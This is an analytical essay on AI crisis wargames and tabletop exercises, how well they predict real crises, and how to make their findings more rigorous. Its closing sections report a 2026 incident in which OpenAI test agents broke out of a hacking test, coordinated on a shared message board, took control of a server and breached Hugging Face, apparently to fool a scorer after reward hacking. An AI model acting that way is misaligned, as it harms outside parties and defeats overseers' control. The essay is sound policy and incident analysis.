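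Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in detail in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. They first invited current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from other agencies that AGI might affect, and then people recommended by invitees and RAND specialists. Many participants were analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks.

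| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current or former US officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Analysts | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

The players don't need to prepare. A run goes like this:

1. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, opens a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each player represents a department but doesn't have to imitate its real head.
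2. A specialist briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions.
3. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response.
4. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again.
5. The facilitator asks what they now think of their first recommendations. In some runs, they also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis.

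A note-taker records the issues the players are trying to settle, the capabilities they wish they had, and the playbooks (response plans written in advance) they think somebody should write. The notes also cover needs the players only imply. RAND analysts who watched the runs then compare the notes and pick out the issues on which the players' decisions depended.

This procedure affects the results of the exercises. If every note-taker looks for missing capabilities and plans, every scenario will probably yield some. A group that thought the existing plans were adequate would give the note-taker much less to write down.

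### Why attribution mattered in Robot Insurgency

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

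All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, because each suspect called for a different response. Players considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

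Two of the three suspects lead to cooperation with China, so the most urgent question is whether China did it. The value of an answer depends on how good the alternatives are. The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Suppose each response would prevent the following share of the remaining damage (all figures are invented):

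| Response | China did it | Someone else did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobilise against China | 60% | 0% |
| Cooperate with China | 10% | 60% |
| Take only the neutral measures | 35% | 35% |

If the players think there is a 40% chance that China did it, mobilising prevents 24% of the damage on average (0.4 × 60), cooperating prevents 40% (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60), and the neutral measures prevent 35%, so cooperating is their best choice. If they knew whether China did it, they could pick the right response and prevent 60%, which is 20 percentage points more than they can expect to prevent without attribution.

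Now suppose the neutral measures prevented 55% of the damage instead. The players would choose them without knowing who the attacker was, and attribution would add only five percentage points. A country with strong defences therefore needs attribution less, and spending on rapid attribution leaves less money for those defences.

Because the scenario made the question of attribution hard to avoid, the players' main contribution was working out that China might be either the enemy or an indispensable partner. Anyone can examine this argument, so it doesn't matter much how many players made it.

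The second turn allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital. They also wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing before any crisis. But the attack had also become much worse by then, so the greater danger could explain some of the change.

Several other needs came up in every run. Players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that uncertainty would push them to respond more aggressively. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a way to attack the rogue AI. Their suggestions for attacking it ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two runs that dealt with the public's reaction, players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

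Players in only one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need to coordinate their response. Every group's plan in turn two relied on working with companies and other governments, so compromised telecommunications may be one of the most important factors in the exercise.

### Rivalry with China

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which the crucial uncertainty was about technology. The players first hear that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claims that it has already achieved AGI and asks the government for support.

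The players had to judge whether such claims were true, and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Those who expected the lead to last favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

People in the same situation recommended different things depending on whether they believed the winner's lead would last, which is better evidence for a critical factor than a list of wishes. But the policy preference may have come first, since someone who already wants to confront China has a reason to believe that the lead will last. Organisers could test whether the belief affects recommendations by giving some groups an intelligence assessment that the lead would last and others an assessment that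 competitors would soon catch up.

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario also feared a lasting shift in power. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system called LING MAO finds and repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the US economy and Taiwan. The evidence suggests that Beijing was involved but doesn't prove it. Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and several called the situation "use-it-or-lose-it".

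The exercise's design largely produced that reaction, because the scenario removed the access and there was no Chinese team to reassure or threaten the players. The players also complained that they knew too little about the rival system, or about how far comparable American models had progressed. That complaint is easier to follow up, because officials can find out how much their own government knows about American models.

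RAND held 26 games on loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026. A synthesis of these games covers five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control. It does not include Robot Insurgency, although that scenario is about an AI that nobody controls.

The Business and Civil Society scenario also appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers another set of 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Another RAND synthesis covers 17 games that were held in Europe or used European scenarios. The three sets probably overlap, so adding them up to get 69 games would count some games twice.

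### Misuse, unrest and lost control

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

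A ranking like this is more useful than an unranked list because a government can't buy everything at once. It also suggests that the most valuable defence against an AI danger may have little to do with AI. Better disease surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak, so it is worth having even if the scenario is unrealistic.

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed a similar exercise for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer releases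 an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to decide whether to act against a company their own government had funded, and they relied on that company's account of its model's risks. The developer's origin may therefore be a critical factor that planners overlook. A crisis plan written for a foreign or purely private company could easily fail when acting against the developer means admitting the government's own mistake.

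The second turn also tests the first turn's remedies. A government can press FlowGPT's developer to restrict access, but it loses most of that leverage once criminals can download an equivalent model. Repairing vulnerable infrastructure helps against both models. Organisers could make more use of this design by asking players, after the second turn, which of their earlier measures would still work.

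The seven Societal Warfare games, in which the organisers scripted China's moves, also led to calls for cooperation with allies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that allies still lack mechanisms for jointly attributing and responding to societal warfare campaigns. The players, who included law students and academics as well as former federal officials, can recognise the need for such mechanisms, but fewer of them would know which ones already exist.

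The Institute for Security and Technology began its Washington simulation of a possible loss of control by presenting its own research on AI misuse, system failures and cybersecurity. The teams then struggled to check the intelligence and contain the system, and with the legal and ethical limits on their actions. The briefing may have led them to some of these subjects. The organisers concluded that current crisis response models may not be equipped for such fast and ambiguous threats. This is a reasonable hypothesis from a single event.

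### Factors that recur

The table shows which factors the organisers' reports list among the main issues, needs or recommendations. For Cyber Surprise, it uses the published account instead. The number of runs is in brackets, and IST is the Institute for Security and Technology. Any factor with a total above one appears in more than one scenario.

| Factor | Robot Insurgency (4) | Two Moonshots (6) | Cyber Surprise (6) | Viral Uplift (10) | Societal Warfare (7) | Europe (3) | IST (1) | Total |
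| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response plans written in advance | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| Knowing what AI systems can do | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 6 |
| Cooperation with other governments | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 5 |
| Working arrangements with AI companies | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 4 |
| Identifying the attacker | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | 3 |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | 3 |
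| Public trust and crisis communication | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Coordination within government | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| Whether the leader keeps its lead | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 2 |
| Early warning of outbreaks | | | | ✓ | | | | 1 |

Response plans are tied for the highest total, but RAND's organisers ask about them in every exercise. Identifying the attacker came up in the three scenarios whose writers had hidden or obscured who was responsible. The players in Two Moonshots and the European exercises knew who they were dealing with, and attribution isn't among those exercises' main results.

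For comparison, RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) is a wargame without AI, about attacks on American infrastructure during a war with China. Its lessons include a need for playbooks, uncertainty about who is responsible, and unclear authority between federal and state governments. These problems therefore seem to be common in large crises generally, or to come from the way people talk about crises in exercises. If the problems are real, fixing them would help in an AI crisis and in many others.

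Knowing what AI systems can do is the table's strongest candidate for a factor specific to AI. It came up in scenarios about cyberattacks, a pandemic and a race for AGI, and with officials from several countries. The organisers are not neutral on this point, since the UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for the British government and presumably thinks other governments should be able to do so too. Still, a ministry can check whether it has anyone who could test a model without the developer's help.

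### From a request to a critical factor

Players who ask for a capability show that they felt its absence. To show that it is a critical factor, organisers would also need evidence that having it would change the players' decisions and that those decisions would change how the crisis ends. A capability could change decisions without changing the outcome. Peter Huang, a participant in the Washington simulation, complained that there was no plan, but also said it seemed impossible to develop one that responds comprehensively to the possible threats.

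Players in Robot Insurgency also didn't have to choose between the capabilities they requested, such as rapid attribution and backup power systems. Organisers could give each player 100 points to divide among the proposed capabilities, preferably after specialists have estimated what each would cost. A player who gave 60 points to backup power and five to attribution would show how strongly they favoured one over the other.

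The counts are also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues often write that "many participants" held a view. Where they are more precise, they count runs rather than people, and an issue can be recorded for a run even if only one person raised it. Suppose each of 12 players has a 20% chance of raising an issue, independently of the others. At least one player will raise it in 93% of runs (1 − 0.8¹²), and it will come up in all four runs 75% of the time. An issue that appears in every run may therefore be one that only a fifth of players would raise.

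It also matters who raised the issue. Thirty-three of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were analysts, and all 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials. An official who says that the government can't shut down selected robots may be speaking from experience, while an analyst may be repeating something from a report. Smith and colleagues don't break the issues down by type of player, although comparing the fourth run with the other three would have been an easy first check.

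More runs of the same scenario can't solve the main problem, which is the lack of a comparison group. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, no group knew who the attacker was, so the exercise can't show whether knowing would have helped. Similarly, interviewing only patients who didn't get a drug can't show whether it works, even if they describe their symptoms very well and all ask for the drug.

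These limits matter less for RAND's stated aims. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and a list of possible gaps gives officials something to investigate. Smith and colleagues say their list includes only the capabilities that players raised and is not exhaustive. They plan to compare results across scenarios. They also plan to judge which policies are best by looking for trends over enough runs of a single scenario, though they will need more than trends in what players ask for to do that.

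RAND's plans for new versions of Robot Insurgency are more promising. In future runs, players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or may start with better-protected infrastructure. RAND also wants players to criticise draft playbooks, which would give the writers specific objections to answer rather than a general request for a plan.

### A stronger procedure

The first improvement is to define each factor before reading the record. Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated the European discussions but list seven, which shows how easily such counts can shift. The word "threshold" causes similar trouble. In Europe it meant the point at which an incident becomes a national crisis, while Viral Uplift players discussed thresholds for escalation and deterrence. A written codebook would say whether these count as the same factor. It should also distinguish four levels:

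- a player mentions the factor
- a player asks for information or a capability related to it
- a player makes a recommendation depend on it
- the group changes its recommendation because of it

The third and fourth levels are much closer to a critical factor than the first two because they show how the answer to a question would change the decision. An example is "If it was China, move the fleet, and if it wasn't, call Beijing", whereas "We need to know who did this" is only a request for information.

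Two people who didn't design the scenario should then code the transcripts separately. For example, they might read 200 passages and mark each one in which a recommendation depends on who the attacker is.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 12 |
| Coder A: no | 8 | 150 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 passages, or 90%. Much of this agreement could be luck, though, because both coders answer "no" most of the time. Coder A says "yes" to 21% of the passages and coder B to 19%, so by chance they would agree on

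0.21 × 0.19 + 0.79 × 0.81 = 0.68

of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Many researchers accept 0.69 for tentative conclusions but want about 0.8 for firm ones. The coders should discuss the 20 disagreements, clarify the codebook and test their agreement again on new passages.

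For its 26 economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. That saves time, but a reviewer who starts from a finished summary may not notice what it leaves out. Someone could code a sample of the notes without seeing the summary, then compare the two to find out how much the tool misses.

Some officials won't speak freely if anyone is recording them. In that case, organisers can use two note-takers who don't compare notes until the end. They can also have every player write down a recommendation, and the main reason for it, before the discussion starts. Organisers can then report how many players held a view instead of writing "many participants", and they can include the views of people who say little in front of a former cabinet member.

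The next step is to vary one condition. To test attribution, an organiser could recruit 16 groups and divide them into eight pairs, matching the mix of officials and analysts within each pair. A coin toss decides which group in each pair learns in the first turn that AI agents are responsible. The other group gets the original scenario, in which the attacker is unknown. Both groups get the same date, damage and courses of action, which avoids the problem with comparing the first and second turns. All facilitators should get the same instructions, and each should lead both groups in a pair.

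The organiser chooses the decision to compare beforehand, for example whether the group recommends asking China that day to help lock down networks. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Which groups recommend asking China | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Only the group that knows the attacker | 6 |
| Only the group that doesn't | 1 |
| Both or neither | 1 |

The last pair shows no difference, which leaves seven. If attribution had no effect, each of the seven would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. So this fairly striking result could be luck. If all seven had gone the same way, the probability would be 1.6%.

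By the same calculation, this design needs at least six pairs, or 12 runs, to reach the usual 5% level. Even then, every pair must go the same way, which would happen by chance 3.1% of the time. With five pairs, the chance is about 6%, so the ten runs of Viral Uplift would have been too few. By October 2025, RAND had held more than four times the minimum number of runs, but had divided them among nine scenarios.

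The ballots can make a small experiment more informative. If players vote before they talk, their votes don't influence one another, so an organiser can treat 16 groups of 12 as 192 separate answers when testing whether attribution changes what individuals want to do. The group results are still necessary, because a persuasive chair or a cautious department can change the decision later.

A third set of groups could be told in the first turn that China was probably responsible, when in fact the AI agents acted alone. Fast attribution can be wrong, and a confident mistake might do more harm than uncertainty. If these groups mobilise against China and then find it hard to ask for its help a week later, a government should invest in assessing how reliable its attribution is, as well as in making it faster.

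This would show only that attribution changes decisions. To estimate its effect on the outcome, the organisers could give each group's recommendations to network engineers and China specialists, without revealing which version the group had played, and ask how far the AI agents would have spread after another week. If the informed groups call Beijing a day earlier but the specialists think China couldn't have stopped the agents anyway, attribution would not be a critical factor in that crisis, because it would have changed the decision but not the outcome.

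## How past exercises compare with the events that followed

A few exercises can be compared with a similar crisis that happened later, which is a harder test than comparing them with specialists' estimates. The useful questions for each are what the players or organisers flagged before the event, what they missed, and whether anyone acted. Evidence of what they flagged should date from before the event, because people looking back on a game tend to remember the parts that came true.

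### What a track record has to include

Most people hear about an exercise only when something like its scenario happens. Suppose organisers hold 400 exercises, and a matching crisis follows 12 of them (invented figures). A journalist who starts from the 12 crises will find that organisers seem to have foreseen each one. The actual hit rate is 3%, which might be no better than that of scenarios picked at random from a list of plausible disasters.

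The research group now called the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped run four well-known exercises. Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005) were about smallpox, and Clade X (2018) was about an engineered virus. Event 201 (2019), the only one famous for its foresight, was about a new coronavirus.

When organisers never claimed to predict anything, a low hit rate is a minor criticism. It matters more whether their exercise identified the factors that decided a later crisis of the same kind. To measure this, researchers could list the decisive factors from the official inquiry into the crisis, then check for them in every earlier exercise on the subject, including the obscure ones. They should also count false alarms, since an exercise that produced 100 worries would probably include most of the decisive factors.

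The cases below are all famous, so they can show how exercises succeed and fail, but not how often.

### The Sigma games and Vietnam

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of political-military games called Sigma between 1962 and 1967. According to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game of 6–9 April 1964 had three teams of about 15 players, two moves and free adjudication. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and the third played China.

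According to *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Ford's account for a CIA journal, the American team bombed North Vietnam, which suffered heavy damage but kept increasing its pressure on the South. The game ended with the Americans having to choose between expanding the war, which they thought might bring in China, and backing down and losing credibility. More senior officials played a second version in September, with a similar result.

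Some of the games' events seem strikingly close to those of the real war. In the Hoover Institution panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024), Jacob Ganz said that the games had US Marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965. The real Marines landed on 8 March. But the landing was an American decision and the players were American officials, so they may partly have been forecasting their own government's plans. By Ford's account, the president had already ordered planning in March 1964 for a bombing campaign that could start at 30 days' notice.

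The forecast that North Vietnam would hold out is more impressive, because it concerned the enemy and contradicted the plan, which hadn't accounted for the enemy's persistence. However, the game didn't discover this, because officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA had already reached the same conclusion in March, after about two weeks of ordinary analysis.

General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, accused the organisers of rigging the game. The umpires ruled by judgement, so he could fairly ask how they knew what bombing would achieve. The United States tried gradual bombing first, and its failure supported the umpires' view of it. But the historian Mark Moyar pointed out on the Hoover panel that the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit the North hard at once. The failure of gradual bombing is weak evidence about that option.

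The players also underestimated the importance of public opinion in the United States and abroad. Two CIA officers who had taken part wrote to their director a week later that the game had given it far too little weight. According to Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, the organisers did recognise in their report that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public.

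The most famous forecast should be treated with the most caution. Ganz credits the games with predicting that more than 500,000 American troops would end up in Vietnam and that there would be mass protests at home. William Sullivan, who played on the enemy side, recalled in his memoirs that a game ended similarly, with draft riots and a stalemate in a fictional 1970. But he seems to have attributed this ending to the 1963 game, which was about Indonesia and Malaysia and never took place because the organisers cancelled it. He probably meant a game from 1962 or 1964. Confirming what the players foresaw would require a document from the time.

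Some players did change their minds, but officials could take the games as an argument either against bombing or for more of it. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had shown that they didn't work. Schneider and Ganz say that the games also reduced CIA director John McCone's confidence in bombing. But Ford reports that McCone wanted any bombing to be sudden and large-scale, so he objected mainly to doing it gradually.

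Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson. McNamara, LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, all dismissed the games. Ford knew of no effect on planning.

*Learning Lessons from American COIN games* (Sizer, 2025) lists three American wargames about Vietnam besides Sigma, two of them on counterinsurgency. A fair assessment of how well wargames predicted the war would have to include those too.

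### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through a scenario in which a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane called Pam flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. In the scenario, according to Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005), over a million people left their homes and the storm destroyed 500,000 to 600,000 buildings. The usual figure for deaths in the scenario is 60,000, though accounts range from 25,000 to 100,000.

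The Senate committee that investigated Katrina concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) that the Pam exercise had foreshadowed most of the storm's effects. The exercise projected 60,000 deaths, more than 30 times the actual toll of fewer than 2,000. In the scenario, water came over the levees, but in Katrina several floodwalls also collapsed. The exercise was still useful despite these errors, because officials needed to plan for shelters, rescue and medical care in both cases.

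Pam's designers could base their assumptions on decades of research into storms and flooding, and New Orleans was already well known to be vulnerable. Organisers of AI exercises lack these advantages. Pam is therefore better evidence that exercises can turn known dangers into practical questions than that they can discover unknown dangers.

Louisiana began seeking federal support for a catastrophe plan in 1999 and waited nearly five years for the money. The exercise, Hurricane Pam, led to draft plans that were still incomplete when Katrina struck. Some officials used ideas from the drafts anyway, with some success, but the committee found that the authorities had ignored or poorly applied many of the lessons. In the final days before landfall, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) warned in internal slides that Katrina could be worse than Pam.

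### Pandemic exercises

In October 2016, more than 900 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The exercise started several weeks into the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so the players didn't have to decide whether to try to stop it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

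Alice, a much smaller British exercise in February 2016, had dealt with MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. The participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, and for a better way to track infected people's contacts. The public didn't see the report until 2021. Someone who studied only Cygnus would wrongly think that British officials had never considered these subjects.

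The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report from October 2019 described shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. Both problems occurred again in the spring of 2020.

Fifteen business, government and public health figures took part in the Event 201 exercise in New York on 18 October 2019. In the scenario, a new coronavirus killed 65 million people in 18 months, and there was still no effective vaccine. Eighteen months into the COVID-19 pandemic, health services had given about two billion vaccine doses. The organisers published their recommendations in January 2020, so there was almost no time to act on them.

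A 2021 exercise on monkeypox matched the name and date of a later event more closely than any other exercise, but it was one of the weakest matches in substance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and the Munich Security Conference held the tabletop exercise in March 2021. Its scenario was an attack with an engineered monkeypox virus in May 2022, the same month in which health authorities detected a real international monkeypox outbreak. The fictional virus resisted existing vaccines and killed 270 million people. The real outbreak was natural, spread mainly through sexual contact, and killed few of those infected, and an existing vaccine worked against it. A plan tailored to the scenario would have prepared for a different kind of emergency.

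| Exercise | Flagged beforehand | Missed or got wrong | Did anyone act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigma, 1964 | North Vietnam would withstand bombing | Public opinion had too little weight in play | A few players objected, but policy didn't change |
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | A flooded city and mass evacuation | Collapsed floodwalls, and far too many deaths | Partly, through unfinished plans |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Health and social care would struggle | Whether to stop the virus from spreading | Partly |
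| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Unclear leadership and supply shortages | A coronavirus instead of influenza | Not enough by early 2020 |
| Event 201, 2019 | Misinformation and disrupted trade | Early vaccines | There was almost no time |
| Monkeypox, 2021 | Weak international warning systems | Natural origin, mode of spread and low death rate | Little visible effect by May 2022 |

### Factors nobody raised and factors people ignored

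The 9/11 Commission blamed a failure of imagination, while the House committee that investigated Katrina called its report *A Failure of Initiative*. Exercises can fail in both ways. If nobody raised a factor, the organisers need a different scenario or different players. Another exercise will probably produce the same warning if officials ignored a factor that players did raise, so somebody needs responsibility for dealing with it, along with money and a deadline.

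Hindsight makes it easy to exaggerate how negligent officials were. Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. Suppose a government could act on only five of them and had no way to tell which would matter. If a single lesson later proved decisive, there would be a 77% chance that it was among the 17 the government had not acted on. Critics would then quote that lesson and forget the other 21. A fairer test is whether officials had good reason at the time to prioritize that lesson. This excuse doesn't apply to the Sigma games, because the failure of bombing was their main result.

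Researchers have little strong evidence on whether exercises improve later performance. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the research on exercises for health emergencies. Many of the studies asked participants what they had learned, which is much easier than measuring what they later did in an emergency. In a later study that Skryabina worked on, health staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing felt better prepared if they had taken part in exercises. But those staff may have been more experienced to begin with, and feeling prepared doesn't mean they treated patients better.

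The evidence for discussing performance afterwards is better. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in a 2013 meta-analysis and found that debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average. This supports Parson's view that a game needs a critical debriefing. However, teams can more easily improve at a task they repeat often than prepare for a crisis that may happen once in a career.

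Organisers could test exercises more directly by choosing at random which hospitals hold one this year and which wait until next year. They could then compare the two groups by running an unannounced drill in every hospital, without waiting for a disaster.

### Robot Insurgency and the Hugging Face incident

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, published in October 2025, the players learn about a week after the cyberattack who carried it out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents about a week later.

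OpenAI gives this sequence of events in its technical report on the incident. Artifactory is the software server that supplied programs to the test machines.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent without internet access tries to get online through Artifactory and fails |
| 26 May | Agents get online, and an internal team notices disallowed access and a shared message board |
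| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to a hacking test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of Artifactory and shut that installation down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
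| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The connection came nine days after the break-in began, seven days after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. Any of these intervals could count as "about a week", so the timing matches only loosely. The scenario also needed some interval between its two turns, and RAND doesn't present the week as a forecast.

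OpenAI's timing depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July concerned activity that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Without the alert or this exchange, identifying the source of the break-in could have taken longer.

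RAND's players and Hugging Face were also uncertain about different things. The players didn't yet know that an AI was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already blamed an autonomous AI system but didn't know which model powered it.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | AI agents outside human control | AI agents that had escaped the limits of a company's test |
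| First unknown | Whether a state, terrorists or AI did it | Whose AI did it |
| Agents' aim | Unknown | Passing the test |
| Harm | 26 deaths and worldwide disruption | Stolen data and credentials, mainly at one company |
| Investigators | The US government | The two companies, with outside help |
| Before the attack | No earlier stage for players to act in | More than two months of warning signs |
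| Afterwards | Agents keep spreading | Activity falls as test runs end |

RAND's players asked for, among other things, a way to identify the owner of an AI agent and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Hugging Face faced both problems in July. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The players also recognised that much of the expertise for analysing a rogue AI was in private companies.

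### What the agents wanted

The most important factor missing from Robot Insurgency was probably the agents' interest in how the test scored them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

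To pass a task, an agent had to hack into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without hacking anything. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it, which led to the attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

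OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems more plausible for the agents on the board, since they could already produce the flags. The agents could have had both motives, though, because they also downloaded private test material that might have contained solutions.

The kind of task seems to have mattered a lot. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. RAND's players couldn't have suggested removing impossible tasks, because nothing in their scenario indicated that the agents were taking a test.

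OpenAI has since tested another possible factor, the instructions and software given to agents. When the agents had the ones OpenAI uses in its commercial products, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is much stronger evidence than a player's request for better safeguards, although OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, so the test can't separate their effects.

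An exercise in which one person plays every copy of an AI can't show how the copies form a group or why most of them stay out of it. The real agents had to find each other, assign work and settle conflicts, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and even if there were only 20,000, just 6% used the main board. Many of the others may never have found it.

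The agents' behaviour could still have been foreseen. Robot Insurgency did not model reward hacking, but AI researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems sometimes find unintended ways to score well, which is what the term means.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In early July, its staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and shut down the compromised server. But the leaders responsible for security incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board, and testing resumed.

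This resembles Pam more than a failure of imagination, since people had seen part of the problem but done too little about it. Robot Insurgency couldn't have tested these decisions, because it began with the attack. A lab could build an exercise around them by telling its on-call staff that test agents are leaving one another notes on a shared server. The staff would have to decide whether to stop an expensive test, and whom to wake up, before they knew anything serious had happened.

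### How much one match is worth

The comparison with Robot Insurgency is a single case, and the match was made after the event. RAND had used nine scenarios by October 2025. If each independently had a 10% chance of resembling a real incident within a year, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. Other organisers had scenarios too. The Washington exercise about a lab that might have lost control of its system arguably came closer to the source of the July incident, although it didn't have the same one-week interval.

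The record of the incident is also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. The account of what staff knew in May and June, and why they let the tests continue, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

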